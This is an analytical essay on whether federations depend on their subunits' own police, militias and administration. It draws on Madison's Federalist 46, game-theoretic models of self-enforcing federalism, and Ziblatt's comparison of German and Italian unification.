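# Whether Federal Safeguards Depend on Subunits' Own Force, Police and Administration

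## What does it mean for a federation to rest on its subunits' capacity?

A federation is a country that divides the work of government between a government for the whole territory, called the centre, and governments for its parts, called subunits. The subunits are states in the United States and India, Länder in Germany, cantons in Switzerland, and provinces in Canada. The European Union, a union of 27 countries, has only some features of a federation, but the same two terms fit it well enough.

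A federation's central government usually has more money than any one subunit and almost always has the army, so it is not obvious why it should leave the subunits' powers alone for long. One answer, which dates from the arguments over the US Constitution in the 1780s, is that the subunits have their own armed men, police and officials, and that the division of powers lasts only while they keep them. James Madison, one of the Constitution's main drafters, rested part of his case on state militias. Whether this answer holds, for militias or for anything else, depends on what capacity means and how it is supposed to protect anyone.

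### Who arrests, who prosecutes and who pays

After a burglary in an Ohio city, a city police officer arrests the suspect. The county's elected prosecutor charges him under Ohio's criminal code, a state judge tries him, and if the jury convicts him, he goes to a state prison. None of these people works for the federal government, and the president cannot dismiss any of them. If the man had been printing counterfeit dollars instead, federal agents could have arrested him, and a US attorney, whom the president appoints, would have prosecuted him in federal court.

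Responsibility for benefits is more mixed. If the burglar's neighbour is retired, a federal agency, the Social Security Administration, sends her pension to her bank account. If she loses a job, a state agency decides her claim for unemployment pay. If she needs help with food, she applies at a county office, although the federal government pays for most of what she gets.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) describes a federation as an arrangement in which a constitution divides powers between two levels of government and neither level can change the division alone. Both governments also act on residents directly, and voters elect both. In a unitary country such as the United Kingdom, parliament may give powers to Scotland and can legally take them back. In a confederation, the centre has only the authority that the members lend it, its decisions typically bind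 member governments rather than their citizens, and members may leave. Many scholars would classify the European Union as a confederation.

This definition doesn't mention police, staff or money. A province could have full constitutional authority over schools without employing a single teacher, and the country would still be a federation on paper. The dispute is over whether it would stay one, and so over federal safeguards. A federal safeguard is anything that keeps the centre from taking over the subunits' powers, such as a court ruling or a stubborn county sheriff. The term is neutral. Southern US states, for example, used their control of courts and elections to oppress Black citizens for generations, and that same control shielded those states from Washington.

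### Force, offices and reach

Coercive capacity means the soldiers, police, prosecutors and jails that a government commands itself. Apart from the armed forces, most of this capacity in the United States belongs to the states and their cities and counties. *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (Gardner and Scott 2022) reports 17,541 state and local agencies with 1,214,000 full-time staff, 788,000 of them sworn officers. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Law Enforcement Officers, 2023* (2026) reports 133,798 federal officers in fiscal 2023, leaving out the armed forces, officers abroad and secretive agencies such as the air marshals. The federal count includes prison officers, so the two do not cover quite the same jobs. The closest like-for-like comparison, from the Bureau's *Federal Law Enforcement Officers, 2016*, is between about 100,000 federal officers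 who mainly did police work and 701,000 sworn officers in general-purpose state and local agencies.

*Federalism for the Worst Case* (Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman 2020) gives a more lopsided ratio for 2008, 1.1 million to 120,000, but its larger number seems to include civilian staff. Gardner and Scott's figures imply about 766,000 sworn officers that year, which would make the ratio a little over six to one. In prosecution, state offices had about 78,000 full-time-equivalent staff in 2007, compared with 11,392 in US attorneys' offices. In 2010 the states had more than 10,600 trial judges, not counting their lower courts, while the whole federal bench had 860 seats.

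The words "commands itself" matter in that definition. Russia's justices of the peace are nominally regional judges, but the federal government sets their number and qualifications and pays their salaries, so even a thousand of them would give a region very little capacity of its own.

Administrative capacity is the officials, records, offices and money with which a government carries out law. American states and localities use theirs to issue birth and death certificates, approve construction, run schools, collect sales and property taxes, and administer elections, including federal ones. Money is probably the part a central government can most easily influence. The online commentary *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* puts dependence on central grants high among the conditions under which subunits stop offering real resistance, whatever their powers on paper.

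Infrastructural capacity results from the other two, and from roads, telephones and much else. *The autonomous power of the state*, by the sociologist Michael Mann (1984), separates two kinds of state power that people confuse. Despotic power is the range of things that rulers may do without negotiating with anyone outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across the whole territory. Mann gives the example of the Red Queen, who can have anyone within reach beheaded but has trouble getting at subjects who are out of sight. The leaders of a modern democracy have no such power over life and death, but they can tax wages at source in every town.

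Mann was writing about states as wholes, so in a federation one has to ask which government has the reach. In his feudal type, the medieval European state governed largely through an infrastructure that magnates, clergy and towns provided and controlled. This is indirect rule, whereas direct rule works through the centre's own officials. Modern federations mix the two, and the mixture differs by policy as well as by country. When an Ohio county office handles federally funded food aid, the programme reaches poor households all over the county through the county's capacity rather than the federal government's. The political scientist Daniel Ziblatt later applied Mann's idea to subunits to explain why some countries became federations at their founding and others did not.

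### Four ways capacity could protect a subunit

Suppose a centre wants a power that the constitution gives to a subunit. The subunit's people and files could hinder the centre through resistance, non-cooperation, indispensability or information, which do not all require the same kind of capacity.

Resistance means making coercion harder. A subunit with armed people at its command can oblige the centre to send more of them, and a centre that foresees this may drop the idea before anyone fires a shot. A hundred thousand federal police officers average about 2,000 per state, and a third of all federal officers in 2016 worked for Customs and Border Protection. To police even a few large states against their will, Washington would have to move officers out of the others. State prosecutors can also make coercion harder. A president can pardon only federal crimes, and the Supreme Court confirmed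 in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) that a state may try a person under its own law for conduct that federal prosecutors have already taken to court. But these figures exclude the army, and resistance also depends on local officers siding with the governor, which being on the payroll doesn't guarantee.

Non-cooperation takes less nerve than obstructing central officers. The subunit keeps its own officials, jails and records out of the matter and leaves the work to the centre. American law allows this under the anti-commandeering rule, which bars Congress from ordering states or their officials to carry out federal programmes. The centre can still enforce its law with its own staff wherever it has enough of them, so the protection depends on how short-staffed the centre is and weakens as the centre hires more people.

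Indispensability concerns the whole of government rather than one law, and it can work without anybody refusing anything. The centre leaves the subunit in place because it has nothing to replace it with. Landau and colleagues point out that since the New Deal of the 1930s few legal doctrines have stood in the way of a far larger federal government. For some 75 years federal criminal law could have reached almost anything, yet the states still do most of the prosecuting. They attribute this partly to the enormous expense of duplicating state institutions, which is a form of indispensability. But they also attribute it to entrenched norms and to the political campaign for "states' rights" after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, and we cannot tell how much each contributed just from the fact that the states still do the work.

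A centre that cannot do without a subunit's officials also has good reason to capture them. Landau and colleagues surveyed democratic decline elsewhere and found that authoritarian governments seem to turn federalism to their own use largely by gaining control of personnel, then using those people to gain more control. The centre's dependence on a state police force may do more to keep the force in existence than to preserve the governor's say over what it does.

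The fourth route is information. Subunits often hold the registers of births, land, drivers and voters, and a centre that does not know who lives where will struggle to tax or arrest people without asking the subunits. Mann noted in 1984 how much information the modern state stores about everyone and how fast it can recall it. In a federation, subunits may hold much of that information. But both governments can use the same records at once, which is not true of police officers. Once the centre has a copy of a register, the subunit can withhold only the updates. Alexander Hamilton, Madison's co-author on the *Federalist* essays, saw a different use for information, expecting state legislatures to watch the centre and raise the alarm. Landau and colleagues doubt that states now do this any better than newspapers and campaign groups.

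### What else might do the protecting

Capacity may matter little if something else holds the centre back. Courts can strike down central laws that trespass on the subunits' powers. Subunits can have a say inside the centre, as American states do through the Senate. Parties may also restrain the centre, since a party that has lost power in Washington has good reason to resist from the states it still governs. Elections may remove an overreaching central government before it gets far. People may also feel more loyal to their subunit than to the centre, and central politicians may know it. *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (2024) lists informal norms, party structures and the separation of powers as the guardrails that scholars usually discuss, and notes that they have written much less about federalism. Landau and colleagues put limited trust in courts, because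 a government trying to take over could capture the central courts too. Loyalty is hard to separate from capacity. Hamilton expected people to love their state governments because those governments ran everyday criminal and civil justice.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong version of the claim is that no federation lasts unless its subunits have capacity of their own. This makes capacity a necessary condition, so a federation that lasted without it would refute the claim, but one that collapsed although its subunits were well armed would not. To count as lasting, a federation must have subunits that still use their powers in ways the centre dislikes, since a constitution can survive as a text long after anyone obeys it. The centre must also at some point have wanted those powers and had the means to take them, because keeping powers that were never under threat proves little.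 Finally, the claim has to name a kind of capacity. If subunits without police or soldiers kept their powers while they ran most of the administration, that would refute the claim about force but not the claim about administration. If even the smallest provincial office counted as capacity, the strong version would be almost impossible to refute, but it would claim very little.

The weak version is that capacity helps, in that it makes a takeover slower, dearer or less likely. Landau and colleagues hold something close to this. They concede that an anti-democratic president with enough determination, support in Congress and time would probably get what he wanted. Their argument is that thousands of state and local officials outside his control would slow him down, perhaps for long enough that the opposition regroups or he loses an election. (Their subject is democracy rather than the division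 of powers. As the Southern states show, a subunit can keep its powers and use them against democracy.)

The weak version is a claim about degree, so no single case can refute it. A pattern across cases could count against it. In federations whose centres tried to take powers from subunits, those with strong police and administration might have lost their powers as fast as those without, or any difference might disappear after accounting for courts and parties. Capacity might even backfire, if a subunit that can fight back provokes a harsher response. In *Can Federalism Protect Subnational Liberal Democracy from Central Authoritarianism?* (2026), the legal scholar James Gardner reports that subunits often resist authoritarian policies and that authoritarian centres tend to punish and suppress them for it. He thinks the most likely outcome, whether the country is federal or unitary, is "competitive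 authoritarianism", in which elections continue but the rulers tilt them in their own favour. He concludes that federalism "may offer little meaningful protection".

This is awkward for the weak version but doesn't settle the matter. Gardner's conclusion is about federal and unitary countries, while the weak version needs a comparison between federations with capable subunits and federations without them. He also asks for more research before anyone draws firm conclusions. The online commentary on his article is much more hopeful than his abstract and treats federalism as a constraint that works when subunits have their own revenue, independent administration and courts that will back them. *Federalism and the Limits of Subnational Political Heterogeneity*, an essay that draws on how ancient and early modern empires controlled their provinces, concludes that the answer is "indeterminate".

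Causation could also run the other way. A centre that does not want to encroach on its subunits has no reason to take away their police, so safe subunits would tend to be well staffed even if their staff did nothing to protect them. The most useful cases are therefore those in which subunits gained or lost capacity for an outside reason, such as a lost war, and we can see what the centre did next.

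## Why did Madison rely on state militias?

James Madison had no cases of that kind to study when he wrote *Federalist 46*. The *New York Packet* printed the essay on 29 January 1788, when the federal government he was defending did not yet exist and New York had not yet decided whether to ratify the Constitution. It was one of a series of essays in which Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay argued for ratification under the pen name Publius. Their opponents, the Anti-Federalists, predicted that the new central government would absorb the states. Madison gave several reasons to doubt this, the last of which was the state militias.

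### Affection, officials and alarm

Madison's argument in *The Federalist 46* starts from his expectation that people would be more attached to their states than to the Union, partly because the states would employ far more people, as he had predicted in *Federalist 45*. More people would hope to rise in state office, and more would have a friend or relative there. As evidence, he cited the war with Britain, when Congress was about as active and important as it was ever likely to be, yet people turned back to their state governments once their early enthusiasm faded. He thought members of Congress would share this attachment, so the federal government would seldom even want to invade the states' powers.

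Madison argued that the states could resist even if the federal government wanted to encroach on them. A state could carry out a popular measure at once through its own officers, and the centre could hardly stop it without force. If a federal measure was unpopular in a state, residents might refuse to co-operate with federal officers, the governor would disapprove, and the legislature would create obstacles. One large state could make serious trouble, and several neighbouring states in agreement could raise obstructions that the centre "would hardly be willing to encounter". Madison admitted that proper federal measures might meet the same resistance if they were unpopular enough, so this safeguard doesn't depend on the state being in the right.

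In *Federalist 27*, Hamilton expected state courts and officials to help enforce federal law. He saw this as an advantage for the central government, which would need less force to get people to obey. But relying on state officials also lets the states obstruct federal law by withholding that help.

Madison thought that if the centre persisted, its encroachments would be "signals of general alarm". The state governments would write to one another, agree on a plan and, if the centre still did not back down, fight it as the colonies had fought Britain.

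### Half a million against thirty thousand

Madison turned to soldiers only at this point. He granted his opponents a scenario he called "visionary", in which the federal government had spent years building an army wholly devoted to it while voters and state governments looked on and paid for it. He wrote that, by the best computation, no country could support a standing army of more than one in a hundred of its people, or one in twenty-five of those able to bear arms, which meant 25,000 or 30,000 men in the United States. They would face a militia of "near half a million" armed citizens, with officers from among themselves, under state governments they trusted.

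The odds come to between 17 and 20 to one, but Madison's argument also relies on the organisation that states provide. The peoples of Europe outnumbered their kings' armies too, and he allowed that guns alone might be enough for them to throw off their rulers. He was sure they would succeed if they also had local governments of their own choosing to direct the force and appoint its officers.

Madison's fractions imply 625,000 to 750,000 men able to bear arms, so he was counting on two-thirds to four-fifths of them to form his militia of half a million. If only one in ten of that half million took the field, they would outnumber the federal army by two to one at best, and training would then matter a great deal.

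Hamilton had already undercut Madison on training. In *Federalist 29*, which appeared nineteen days before Madison's essay, he called the project of disciplining the whole militia "futile" because soldiering takes time to learn. He put the cost of drilling everyone properly at nearly a million pounds a year in lost work. He thought ordinary people could be asked, at most, to own proper arms and assemble once or twice a year. He wanted a select corps of moderate size instead, which he considered the best possible security against a standing army. Neither essay explains how the states would get a militia as large as Madison's and as good as Hamilton's.

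Madison's evidence was the recent victory over the British, which he thought should persuade anyone who knew about it. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the militias fought alongside a regular army, and in Madison's scenario the regulars would be on the other side. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Understanding the Creation of the U.S. Armed Forces* (2007), the militias fought the war's first battles and kept supplying large numbers of partly trained men for short periods, but citizen-soldiers alone could not have beaten a professional army. The Continental Army, a small regular force, supplied the skill and staying power. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *1776* calls the colonial militia "more a concept than a capability" because so many men had exemptions and those who served were so poorly prepared.

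One argument in Madison's favour is that the army would have to govern the states as well as defeat their militias, so the militias could resist without winning open battles. Thirty thousand men over thirteen states is about 2,300 per state, and the central government would need them to collect taxes, guard courthouses and protect its officials among hostile neighbours. Such an army might beat every militia it met and still fail to govern. I give this more weight than the ratio of 17 to one, though it supports a claim about occupation, while Madison's claim was about battle.

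### Who arms the militia, and whom does it obey?

The Constitution divides control of the militia between Congress and the states. Congress may call it out "to execute the Laws of the Union, suppress Insurrections and repel Invasions". It may also provide for "organizing, arming, and disciplining" the militia, and for governing any part of it in federal service. The states appoint the officers and train the men, but the training must follow "the discipline prescribed by Congress".

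The Anti-Federalists replied that a militia which Congress organises, arms and calls out is a strange safeguard against Congress. If Congress wanted the state militias weak, it could neglect to arm them without alarming anyone, and later cite their weakness as a reason for a bigger army. It could also call them into its own service to execute the laws of the Union, which a central government taking over state powers would surely claim to be doing.

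Hamilton reported other fears in *Federalist 29*, mostly to ridicule them. Some opponents thought that Congress would form select corps of "the young and the ardent" and use them as a tool of arbitrary power. Others imagined the centre marching Virginians five or six hundred miles to subdue Massachusetts, and Massachusetts men just as far to subdue Virginia. Hamilton answered that a centre with a useful militia at its call would have less need of a standing army and less excuse for one. He also argued that militiamen sent to enslave their countrymen would march on the tyrants instead, and that the states would always have "a preponderating influence over the militia" because they alone would appoint its officers.

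Madison has to rely mostly on the last of these answers. The first concerns whether there will be an army, so it doesn't help him once one exists. Appointing the officers does give the states some control over the militia, but the militia of 1788 was only partly their own force. The states ran it in peacetime, but the federal government could take it over in what Congress defined as an emergency.

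It is also unclear that militiamen would follow their officers against their own sympathies. According to a note in Deudney (1995), *The Philadelphian system*, the Massachusetts militia refused to put down indebted farmers who rebelled in the west of the state in 1786 under Daniel Shays, a retired officer. In *Federalist No. 28* Hamilton cited Massachusetts, which had to raise special troops, to show that a state too may sometimes need "a different kind of force". The episode partly supports Madison, since men who won't fire on their neighbours for a governor are unlikely to do it for a president, but it also means that the governor can't count on them.

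In 1794 President Washington called out militia from Pennsylvania and three nearby states against Pennsylvanians who were resisting a federal tax on whiskey, and some 13,000 came. This doesn't refute Madison, because he was writing about usurpation and the tax was lawful. But it shows that state-appointed officers would march for the federal government against people in another state if they thought the government was in the right.

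Madison's phrase "the people on their side" also leaves out people whom their state government oppressed, such as the enslaved, who had no reason to defend its powers. *The State, War-Making & Democratization in the United States* argues that American military capacity has often harmed democracy. The main exceptions it names are the two Reconstructions, after the Civil War and in the civil rights era, when federal force helped extend democracy.

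### A union without a monopoly of force

Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force (cited in Fletcher 2023). In *The Philadelphian system*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that the Union between 1787 and 1861 was neither a state, because it had no such monopoly, nor a set of independent states, because its members had too little autonomy.

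Deudney calls this third kind of order "negarchy", which he defines as the institutions needed "to prevent simultaneously anarchy and hierarchy" (quoted in *A More Perfect Union*, Craninckx's 2023 master's thesis on the *Federalist* essays). On this view, people face two dangers, attack from outside and despotism at home, and the usual remedy for one makes the other worse, since a government strong enough to keep all its enemies out is also strong enough to oppress. Deudney cites John Locke's remark that one man who commands 100,000 others is a worse threat than 100,000 single men. In the ordinary European model, which Deudney describes in *Binding sovereigns* (1996), the state monopolises violent power inside its borders, whereas the Americans divided that power.

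On this reading, the militias were a last resort, but they also helped keep the Union from being a hierarchy in ordinary times. That fits Madison's view that the central and state governments were two agents of the same people and neither was master of the other.

It is harder to tell whether the states' arms were what restrained the centre. Deudney discusses several other things that held the Union together. One was the Missouri Compromise of 1820, under which Congress admitted states in pairs, one free and one slave, so that neither section could dominate the centre. He also mentions a rival account by Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist in international relations, who saw the founding as an event in the history of one nation, unusual in size but not in form. If Americans already thought of themselves as one people, the states' arms may have had little to do with the centre's restraint.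 The Union's lack of a monopoly on force shows only that the states could have resisted, not that the centre ever held back for that reason. Armed subunits can also fight for a bad cause, as the southern states did for slavery in the Civil War, which ended the system.

### When one state gives way and several do not

Madison's general alarm works only if the states respond to it together. De Figueiredo and Weingast (2005), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, use game theory to study when states would do this. They call a federal constitution self-enforcing if the centre and the states all do better by keeping to it than by breaking it, so that it needs no outside party to enforce it.

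In the simplest version of the model with a centre, each state pays one unit per round into a common pot for things like defence. The centre returns an amount *x* to each state and keeps the rest. Because pooling makes money go further, each returned unit is worth θ units to the state, with θ greater than one. A state therefore earns θ*x* − 1 per round by staying, and it will leave if *x* falls below 1/θ. The centre could take the whole pot once, but every state would then leave. It does better by continuing to return *x* each round, as long as *x* is no higher than δ, the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. If θ is 1.5 and δ is 0.9, the union can last at any *x* between 0.67 and 0.9. Each state's gain from the union rises from nothing at the bottom of that range to 0.35 per round at the top, where the centre still keeps 0.1 from each.

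The amount the centre returns within this range depends on what the states are prepared to punish. If each state has its own idea of when the centre has gone too far, the centre may be able to return very little. If the states agree beforehand on an amount below which they will all leave, they will set it at the top of the range. De Figueiredo and Weingast argue that a constitution can provide such a trigger, because every state can look up what counts as an encroachment and knows that the others can too.

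Force makes leaving harder, since a state that secedes may expect the centre to send an army. The harder it is to leave, the less the centre has to return to the states. De Figueiredo and Weingast also assume that whatever makes the centre more useful makes leaving harder. One of their examples is the power to call up the state militias, which improves national defence and makes secession easier to punish. The Anti-Federalists made a similar complaint. By the same logic, a militia that obeyed the state would make leaving easier and so improve the state's terms with the centre.

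A simpler game, with invented payoffs, illustrates why the states need to act together. Madison's half million militiamen, spread evenly over thirteen states, would give each about 38,000. If one regular soldier is worth three militiamen, an army of 30,000 is a match for 90,000 militia. It would defeat one state, or two with 77,000 men between them, but lose to three with 115,000. In the game, the centre demands some power from every state. A state's payoff is −4 if it gives up the power, −10 if it fights and loses, and −1 if it fights and wins.

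| What the state expects | Cost of giving way | Cost of resisting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other state, or only one, will fight | 4 | 10 | Give way |
| At least two others will fight | 4 | 1 | Resist |

With the same militias, all thirteen states may give way or all thirteen may resist, depending on what they expect of each other. If a state thinks there is a probability *p* that at least two others will fight, its expected loss from resisting is *p* + 10(1 − *p*), which is less than 4 only if *p* is above two-thirds. The states therefore have to be fairly sure of each other before they resist. A constitutional limit may give them that confidence if everyone can see when the centre crosses it, and a centre that expects three states to fight will not make the demand.

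The example favours Madison's argument because it leaves out each state's temptation to let the other three do the fighting. It also assumes that the centre makes its demand of every state at once, when a cleverer centre would start with one state and leave the rest alone. De Figueiredo and Weingast find something similar when leaving is harder for some states than for others. The centre squeezes the states that would find it hardest to leave, perhaps the small ones, and treats the others well, which then have little reason to risk a war for the rest.

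Madison described the contest as one set of representatives against thirteen sets, with the whole people behind the thirteen. He concluded that if the federal government depended on the people, it wouldn't scheme against them. If it didn't, it would lack their confidence and the states would defeat it. This argument doesn't cover a federal government that most of the states support and a few detest, though Madison gave an example of this problem himself when he wrote that in the quarrel with Britain "the more numerous part invaded the rights of the less numerous part".

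The one clear case of a state acting alone in the first decades of the Union was South Carolina, which claimed a right to nullify federal laws within its borders and used that claim against the tariff in the crisis of 1828 to 1833. President Andrew Jackson defeated nullification, but de Figueiredo and Weingast argue that he also helped build a near-national consensus that the centre should keep out of most economic regulation, which suited the slave states because it left slavery alone. His Democratic party won elections on that consensus and so had no wish to break it. De Figueiredo and Weingast see a similar pattern thirty years earlier, when John Adams's administration jailed opposition newspaper editors and the backlash helped Thomas Jefferson win the presidency in 1800. In both cases they trace the limits on the centre to voters and parties rather than militias.

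De Figueiredo and Weingast's example from outside America involves provinces that had no armies, only tax offices and each other's support. In 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, the Chinese premier Li Peng tried to take back the provinces' control over their revenue. The governor of Guangdong refused at a meeting of provincial governors, and so many of the others sided with him that Li backed down. De Figueiredo and Weingast read this as the trigger at work. Five years later, however, the central government rewrote the tax system in its own favour.

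## Do federations need capable subunits at the start?

The American states had governments, courts and militias before they formed a Union, so Madison never had to ask what a centre should do with neighbours that could barely govern themselves, but the men who unified Germany and Italy in the nineteenth century did. Otto von Bismarck, the chief minister of Prussia, built a federation around the strongest of the German states. Count Cavour, the prime minister of Piedmont in north-west Italy, started from a much weaker state, and the kingdom that formed around it was unitary. The best-known theory of how federations begin predicts something closer to the reverse, with strong core states forming unitary governments and weaker ones forming federations.

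### Riker's bargain

The American political scientist William Riker published the theory in 1964. As Volden (2004) summarises it in *Origin, Operation, and Significance*, a federation begins as a bargain among political leaders who have expansion and war in mind. Some want more territory but are not quite strong enough to take it from their neighbours, while others fear invasion and cannot hold out alone. The stronger side offers union and lets the weaker side keep some powers, which it would have no reason to do if it could conquer easily.

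Riker's definition of a federal constitution, quoted in *Are Federal Systems Better than Unitary Systems* (2012), requires some guarantee that each level of government can act on its own in at least one area, "even though merely a statement in the constitution". His theory of the federal bargain explains why leaders give this guarantee. He looked mainly to political parties to explain how much power the centre later gathers.

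The political scientist Jenna Bednar writes in her review of Daniel Ziblatt's book *Structuring the State* that scholars long ago showed Riker's conditions to be insufficient. States that fear invasion can sign an alliance and stay separate, as they often have, so this fear alone doesn't predict which states will federate.

### Strong Prussia, weak Piedmont

Ziblatt (2004), in *Rethinking The Origins of Federalism*, challenged the other half of the bargain argument, that only a weak centre makes federal concessions. He compared Prussia's share of population, territory and military spending among the states that became Germany with Piedmont's share among those that became Italy.

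Piedmont had a much smaller share of the population of the country it helped to found than Prussia did. *The Socio-Institutional Divide* (Felice 2018) gives 2.8 million people for Piedmont proper in 1861, 0.8 million for Liguria and 0.6 million for the island of Sardinia, all of which the Piedmontese king already ruled. Together they had 4.2 million of Italy's 25 million people, or 17 per cent. Prussia had about three-fifths of the population of the German Empire of 1871 and two-thirds of its territory, according to *Building a Nation State*, though this includes land that Prussia annexed in 1866. Prussia's share of the population was about three and a half times Piedmont's.

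Piedmont was also militarily weak. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025) write in *The Italian War of Independence 1859–1860* that Cavour learned from the war of 1848 that Piedmont could not defeat Austria, which held much of northern Italy. Under Riker's theory, Piedmont should have been the one to offer federal terms.

Ziblatt also considered whether ideas, regional loyalties or wealth could explain the difference. Italy had plenty of federalists, among them liberals, southern autonomists and Catholics who wanted a league of princes under the pope. In July 1858 Cavour himself wrote to his king about a plan he had just discussed with Napoleon III for a confederation of Italian states with the pope as president. Regional loyalties were strong in both countries. Ziblatt cites estimates that Prussia was on average 1.9 times as rich per head as the states it absorbed, and Piedmont 1.7 times.

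The Italian figure now looks too high. Felice's newer estimates put Piedmont's output per head only 7 per cent above the national average in 1871. They use modern borders and a date ten years after unification, but that can't explain so large a difference. If anything, the revision helps Ziblatt, since it weakens the idea that Italy centralised because a rich core had to support poor regions.

### What a capable neighbour can offer

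Ziblatt's own explanation is the subunits' infrastructural capacity, a concept he takes from Mann. In *Structuring the State*, he defines it as the ability to tax, keep order, regulate society and generally govern.

The argument starts from what founders want from union, such as revenue, soldiers, a larger market and public order. Suppose a neighbouring state has a constitution, a parliament and a working administration. Its ministers can negotiate a treaty and commit their people to it, because parliament can ratify it and officials in every district can carry it out. After union, the same officials keep collecting taxes, calling up conscripts and maintaining order. The centre gets these benefits without replacing anybody, so it can leave the state's government in place and concede some authority to it.

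If the neighbour has an absolute ruler, few officials and subjects close to revolt, the founders cannot rely on his promises. He may soon lose power, and he could not raise the taxes even if he kept it. The founders come to see his regime as an obstacle, so they conquer the territory and send in their own officials. Ziblatt's ironic conclusion is that leaders who want a federation may be unable to form one because their neighbours have governed badly.

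He thinks coercion and co-operation go together in the founding of every state, including federations. Bismarck, for example, fought three wars.

### Florence and Naples, Munich and Stuttgart

Cavour tried repeatedly to negotiate. In the spring of 1859, his envoy in Florence sought to bring Tuscany into the coming war against Austria. Tuscany's ruler, Grand Duke Leopold II, who had abolished its constitution in 1852, stayed neutral. On 27 April crowds filled the streets, Leopold's troops would not act against them, and he left. Tuscans voted to join Piedmont in March 1860.

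Tuscany is a doubtful example of a state that couldn't govern itself, because a provisional government under Baron Bettino Ricasoli ran it until unification. But it did lack an established regime with something to lose by giving up independence.

The Kingdom of the Two Sicilies, which covered Sicily and the southern mainland, fits the theory better. More than a third of all Italians lived there, under an absolute monarch in Naples. Felice writes that the monarchy kept the middle class out of public affairs, and that the early Mafia and Camorra arose because the state could not maintain order or provide justice. In May 1860 the nationalist Giuseppe Garibaldi landed in Sicily with about a thousand volunteers, and by September he was in Naples. Cavour sent the Piedmontese army south to take charge. The new kingdom then ruled its provinces through centrally appointed prefects, and a large part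 of its army spent the early 1860s fighting rebels and bandits in the south.

Ziblatt measured capacity by how well each Italian state could tax, conscript and control its population. Some of Felice's figures, which he warns are not always reliable, are relevant to how well the states controlled their populations.

| Territory | Population, 1861 (millions) | Letters received per person, 1862 | Illiterate, 1861 (%) | Primary school enrolment, 1861 (%) |
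|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piedmont and Liguria | 3.6 | 6.1 | 54 | 93 |
| Island of Sardinia | 0.6 | no figure | 90 | 29 |
| Lombardy | 3.3 | 5.3 | 54 | 90 |
| Tuscany | 1.9 | 3.1 | 74 | 32 |
| Two Sicilies | 9.2 | 1.6 | 87 | 18 (mainland only) |

The gap in schooling between north and south was far wider than the gap in output, which agrees with Ziblatt's finding that his measures of capacity track regional income only weakly. But Lombardy had as many children in school as Piedmont and still got no federal terms. Austria had governed it as a province until 1859, so Cavour had no Lombard government to bargain with. Evidently, an orderly, literate society is not enough to secure federal terms without a government of its own. Annexation by a capable core did not guarantee capable government either. The Piedmontese crown had ruled the island of Sardinia for well over a century, yet the island's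 schools were not much better than those around Naples.

The south German states, by contrast, had parliaments and professional civil services, under constitutions dating from 1818 in Bavaria and Baden and 1819 in Württemberg. All three sided with Austria in the war of 1866 and lost to Prussia within weeks. Bismarck made peace and signed military alliances with them instead of annexing them. They fought beside Prussia against France in 1870 and joined the new empire by treaty. Bavaria kept its own railways and post, and its king commanded its army in peacetime. The empire passed most of the important laws and the states' officials carried them out, an arrangement now called executive federalism.

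Ziblatt calls such states "parliamentary", but that is somewhat overstated. According to *Building a Nation State*, most of the German states still had princes with broad control over ministers and officials, and their parliaments left government to the well born. Bismarck bargained mainly with monarchs who had armies as well as good civil services, so the German case cannot show whether administration or force won them their terms.

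### Why Prussia swallowed Hanover

Hanover and Saxony both sided with Austria in 1866, and both had constitutions and trained officials. Prussia annexed Hanover but kept Saxony as a state within its new confederation. In a footnote, Ziblatt attributes the difference to geography and diplomacy rather than state capacity. Hanover lay between Prussia's eastern and western provinces, so annexing it joined them. France and Austria insisted on Saxony's independence but not Hanover's.

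An efficient civil service makes a state worth having as a partner, but it also makes the state worth seizing, since the conqueror can keep using its tax administration. This is a bigger problem for the theory than a footnote suggests.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two theories fit together. Suppose a well-run province would bring the centre 10 a year under direct rule and 6 under federal terms. The centre will annex it if conquering and holding it costs less than 4 a year. A badly run province might also yield 10 under direct rule, but the centre would have to spend 3 on sending officials, and federal terms would bring in only 1. The centre will annex that province if conquering and holding it costs less than 6. If the cost is 5, the well-run province gets federal terms and the badly run one does not, which is Ziblatt's result. If the cost is 2, the centre annexes both,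 which is more or less what happened to Hanover. Capacity improves a province's chances of getting federal terms, but only where conquest is already costly for other reasons.

Riker's defenders could rescue his account of Italy by measuring a founder's strength against the opposition it faced at the time. Piedmont was small compared with the whole peninsula, but it never had to fight all of it. In 1859 it had the French army on its side, and in 1860 it moved into states whose rulers had already fallen or were falling. Prussia was large, but it had to take France and Austria into account. By this measure, Riker does better on both countries than Ziblatt allows. Ziblatt's defenders could reply that the Bourbons in Naples fell so easily partly because their state was weak in exactly his sense. With only two countries to compare, it is hard to tell which account is right.

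### Seventeen countries and some colonies

Ziblatt's wider evidence is a count of seventeen European states at the time of their first modern national constitution.

| | Became federal | Became unitary |
|---|---|---|
| Regions had parliaments, constitutions and administrations | 3 (Switzerland 1848, Germany 1871, Austria 1920) | 1 (Denmark 1849) |
| Regions lacked modern parliamentary institutions | 0 | 13 |

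If three federations were distributed at random among seventeen countries, the chance of all three being in the top row would be 4 in 680, or about 0.6 per cent. This figure overstates the evidence, because neighbouring countries copy one another and Ziblatt knew how each case had turned out when he classified it. He suggests that Denmark stayed unitary because nobody there was promoting federal ideas. That is plausible, but it explains an exception to his theory with a factor he had set aside for Italy.

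His book counts four federal states in contemporary Europe rather than three, and the fourth is presumably Belgium, which began as a unitary state in the 1830s and became federal in 1993. When Belgium was founded, its regions had no governments of their own to bargain with. The central parliament created those governments much later. So not every federation needs capable subunits at the start, though those that form when existing states unite may need them.

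Bednar criticises Ziblatt's coding because he names three components of capacity (the rationalisation of the state, its institutionalisation and its embeddedness in society) but leaves them "essentially undefined" in his opening chapter. Instead he uses three shorthand terms: constitutional, parliamentary and administratively modernised. She thinks his archival work makes up for this, but adds that the data divide less sharply than his argument does. This lack of definition seems to matter more than she allows. Tuscany lacked a constitution but had a serviceable administration, so its place in the table depends on which of the three terms one stresses.

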